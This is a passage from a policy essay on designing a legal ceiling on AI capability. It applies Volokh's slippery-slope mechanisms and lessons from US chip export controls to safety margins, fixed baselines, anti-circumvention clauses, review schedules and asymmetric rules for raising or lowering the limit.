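(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *b*

Suppose that exempting a powerful medical model would bring 10 units of benefit, and a later decision to raise the ceiling for everyone would do 1,000 units of harm. If the exemption raises the chance of that decision from 5% to 5.5%, it adds 5 units of expected harm, and the legislature should grant it. If the chance rises to 7%, the exemption adds 20 units, and the legislature should refuse. Granting an exemption can also lower the chance. Volokh notes that blocking a modest proposal may anger the public enough to make the extreme one more likely.

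Showing that A and B differ in principle does not answer the slippery slope argument. A legislator may see a clear distinction between a medical model and a general one, but later legislators, judges and voters may not respect it. Volokh would therefore ask anyone who predicts a slope to explain how A would lead to B. The table applies some of the mechanisms he describes to a ban on superintelligence.

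| Mechanism | How the line could rise | How the line could fall |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of small changes | Voters ignore each slightly higher limit | Voters ignore each newly restricted skill |
| Changed attitudes | People assume that legal systems must be safe | People assume that skills related to a banned one must be dangerous |
| Political power | Companies and users who depend on strong AI lobby for more | Restricted companies close, leaving fewer opponents |
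| Momentum | A win for industry makes it look unbeatable | A win for campaigners does the same for them |
| Cost of administration | Officials abandon a limit that is hard to apply | Officials replace it with a broader ban that is easier to apply |

Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that attitudes change because people tend to infer from a law's existence that the reasons for it are sound. The last row draws on Volokh's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, which points out that a compromise can fail simply because it is a burden to administer. That is a risk for any ban that requires officials to decide whether hundreds of small improvements are "material".

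Support for a higher ceiling can grow as more voters rely on AI, even if opinion among users and non-users stays the same. Suppose 30% of voters rely on AI agents at work, and 80% of them want a higher ceiling, compared with 35% of other voters. Total support is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 35%, or 48.5%. If the share who rely on agents grows to 40%, support rises to 53%, and a proposal to raise the ceiling would pass.

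Naming a mechanism does not prove that it will operate. Volokh lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation, but finds only two fairly plausible. He also quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that restricting cigarette machines would not lead to a total ban on smoking in public places. By 2000 the official's commission had banned smoking in restaurants and taverns. The restriction may have helped bring about the ban, or public opinion may have turned against smoking anyway.

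The AI industry is already large and has hundreds of millions of users, so its political power is probably the strongest reason to expect the line to rise. The strongest reason to expect it to fall is probably the need to close loopholes, which has driven much of the tightening of chip controls.

### Safety margins and a fixed baseline

A safety margin can allow for some of the growth between inspections. If a company may improve a system by up to 10% per version without review, and releases four versions a year, the system can become 46% stronger between annual inspections, so an inspector should approve it only if it is below about 68% of the ceiling. This margin is separate from the one for test error, and a system near the ceiling may need both.

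Companies will treat the lower figure as the new line and keep their systems just below it. Under the 2023 chip rules, sellers of some chips just below the limit had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. An AI regulator could likewise require notice before anyone releases a system that scores within the margin. It would then know which systems were close to the ceiling without having to ban them all.

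A margin only delays creep, because the next year's growth starts from a higher level. To stop it, the law has to add up the small steps. The table uses the earlier example of a company that releases ten versions, each 8% better than the last, and shows what happens when the regulator compares them with different baselines.

| Comparison | First review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Never | 116% gain with no reviews |
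| Last version reviewed | Version 2 | 116% gain with five reviews, if all are approved |
| Fixed baseline, with total gain capped at 50% | Version 2 | Version 6 is blocked, at 59% above the baseline |

Comparing each version with the last one reviewed is a large improvement, but reviewers see a gain of only about 17% each time and may approve every one. With a fixed baseline, they see the total gain. The baseline should be the same for all companies, or a company could reset its total to zero by launching a new product.

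The regulator would need to keep a secure copy of the baseline system. Tests become too easy as models improve, and the only reliable way to compare a 2036 model with a 2026 one may be to give both the same new test. The baseline record should also list the system's tools, its permissions and the number of copies running, so that the hospital's assistant would come up for review when it started ordering medical tests by itself. To limit dependence on the AI, the law could require operators of essential services to work without it for a day or two each year. A hospital that failed the exercise would have to hire people before it could give the assistant any more authority.

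### Anti-circumvention clauses

The 2023 chip rules also applied to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a firm could not avoid them by buying through an office abroad. A ban on superintelligence needs similar provisions for companies under common control. It also needs a general clause, because nobody can list every workaround in advance. The clause could let the regulator treat a system as over the limit if it scores below the limit on tests but its ability in ordinary use exceeds it.

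Raimondo suggested going further and having officials tell companies that "our intent is to deny China technologies that can do XYZ", not just give them a number, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'*. Stating the purpose helps companies that want to comply, but it would be unfair to imprison somebody who obeyed the number and missed the intent. A general clause should therefore work through orders about future conduct, as clause 29 of the UK bill does. The bureau did roughly this with the A800 when it restricted further sales without punishing Nvidia for earlier ones.

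Such a clause deters companies only if the regulator acts quickly. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) interpreted the new chip rules as a signal that companies should not "even bother" designing powerful chips for China, because the rules would eventually cover them. Nvidia announced three more chips for China the month it was published and sold one of them, the H20, for over a year, so ignoring the signal was probably profitable.

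### Scheduled review

A fixed timetable makes the regulator review the line even when no company or campaign group is asking for a change. The right interval depends on how fast AI improves. The leading models' time horizon was recently doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold between annual reviews and about threefold between six-monthly ones. Reviews every five years, normal for many kinds of regulation, would be useless at this pace.

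Reviewers should answer the same published questions each time, including whether the line has blocked anything harmless. Otherwise they will tend to collect only evidence of danger.

Reviews also create a timing problem. Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that longer notice would help them comply with new rules. The bureau replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. It had instead imposed the rule first and revised it after taking comments. If an AI regulator announced that the ceiling would fall in six months, laboratories would have a strong reason to train their largest models before then. A lower ceiling should therefore take effect at once for new training, with comments afterwards. The regulator loses nothing by taking comments before it raises the ceiling.

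### Different rules for loosening and tightening

The same reasoning supports making the line harder to raise than to lower. A regulator that lowers the line too far can correct the mistake later, but if the supporters of a ban are right about the danger, one that raises it too far may never get the chance. The 14-day rule suggests that the simplest way to make loosening harder is to put the line in a statute, so that only the legislature can raise it.

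But unequal rules for raising and lowering the ceiling can themselves produce a ratchet, even when proposals are balanced. Suppose a regulator is equally likely each year to propose raising the ceiling by 10% or lowering it by 10%. Every reduction takes effect, but only a quarter of the increases do. On average the ceiling falls by 3.75% a year, to about 68% of its original level after ten years.

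The law can prevent much of this drift by making reductions temporary. An official could lower the ceiling immediately, but the old level would return after a year unless the legislature confirmed the change. Officials could still act quickly in an emergency, but a permanent reduction would need the same vote as a permanent increase. The legislature might confirm every reduction out of caution, so the regulator should also have no power to shorten the statute's list of exempt designs, such as protein predictors.

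Volokh gives another reason for such a list. Firm legal protection for a right can make people more willing to accept small limits on it, because they no longer fear that those limits will grow. A biotechnology company that would otherwise fight any ban on superintelligence might accept one that guaranteed its own tools would stay legal. Volokh also suggests packages in which each side gains something, so that neither builds momentum. For example, a legislature could raise the ceiling for medical models in the same bill that tightened the rules on automated AI research.

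The regulator should also have no financial interest in granting exceptions. The Congressional Research Service points out that US law already forbids the Bureau of Industry and Security from charging for export licences, yet in August 2025 the government approved H20 chip sales on terms that gave it 15% of the proceeds. A ban on superintelligence should rule out such payments, whatever they are called, because a government that earns money from each exception will find it harder to refuse the next one.
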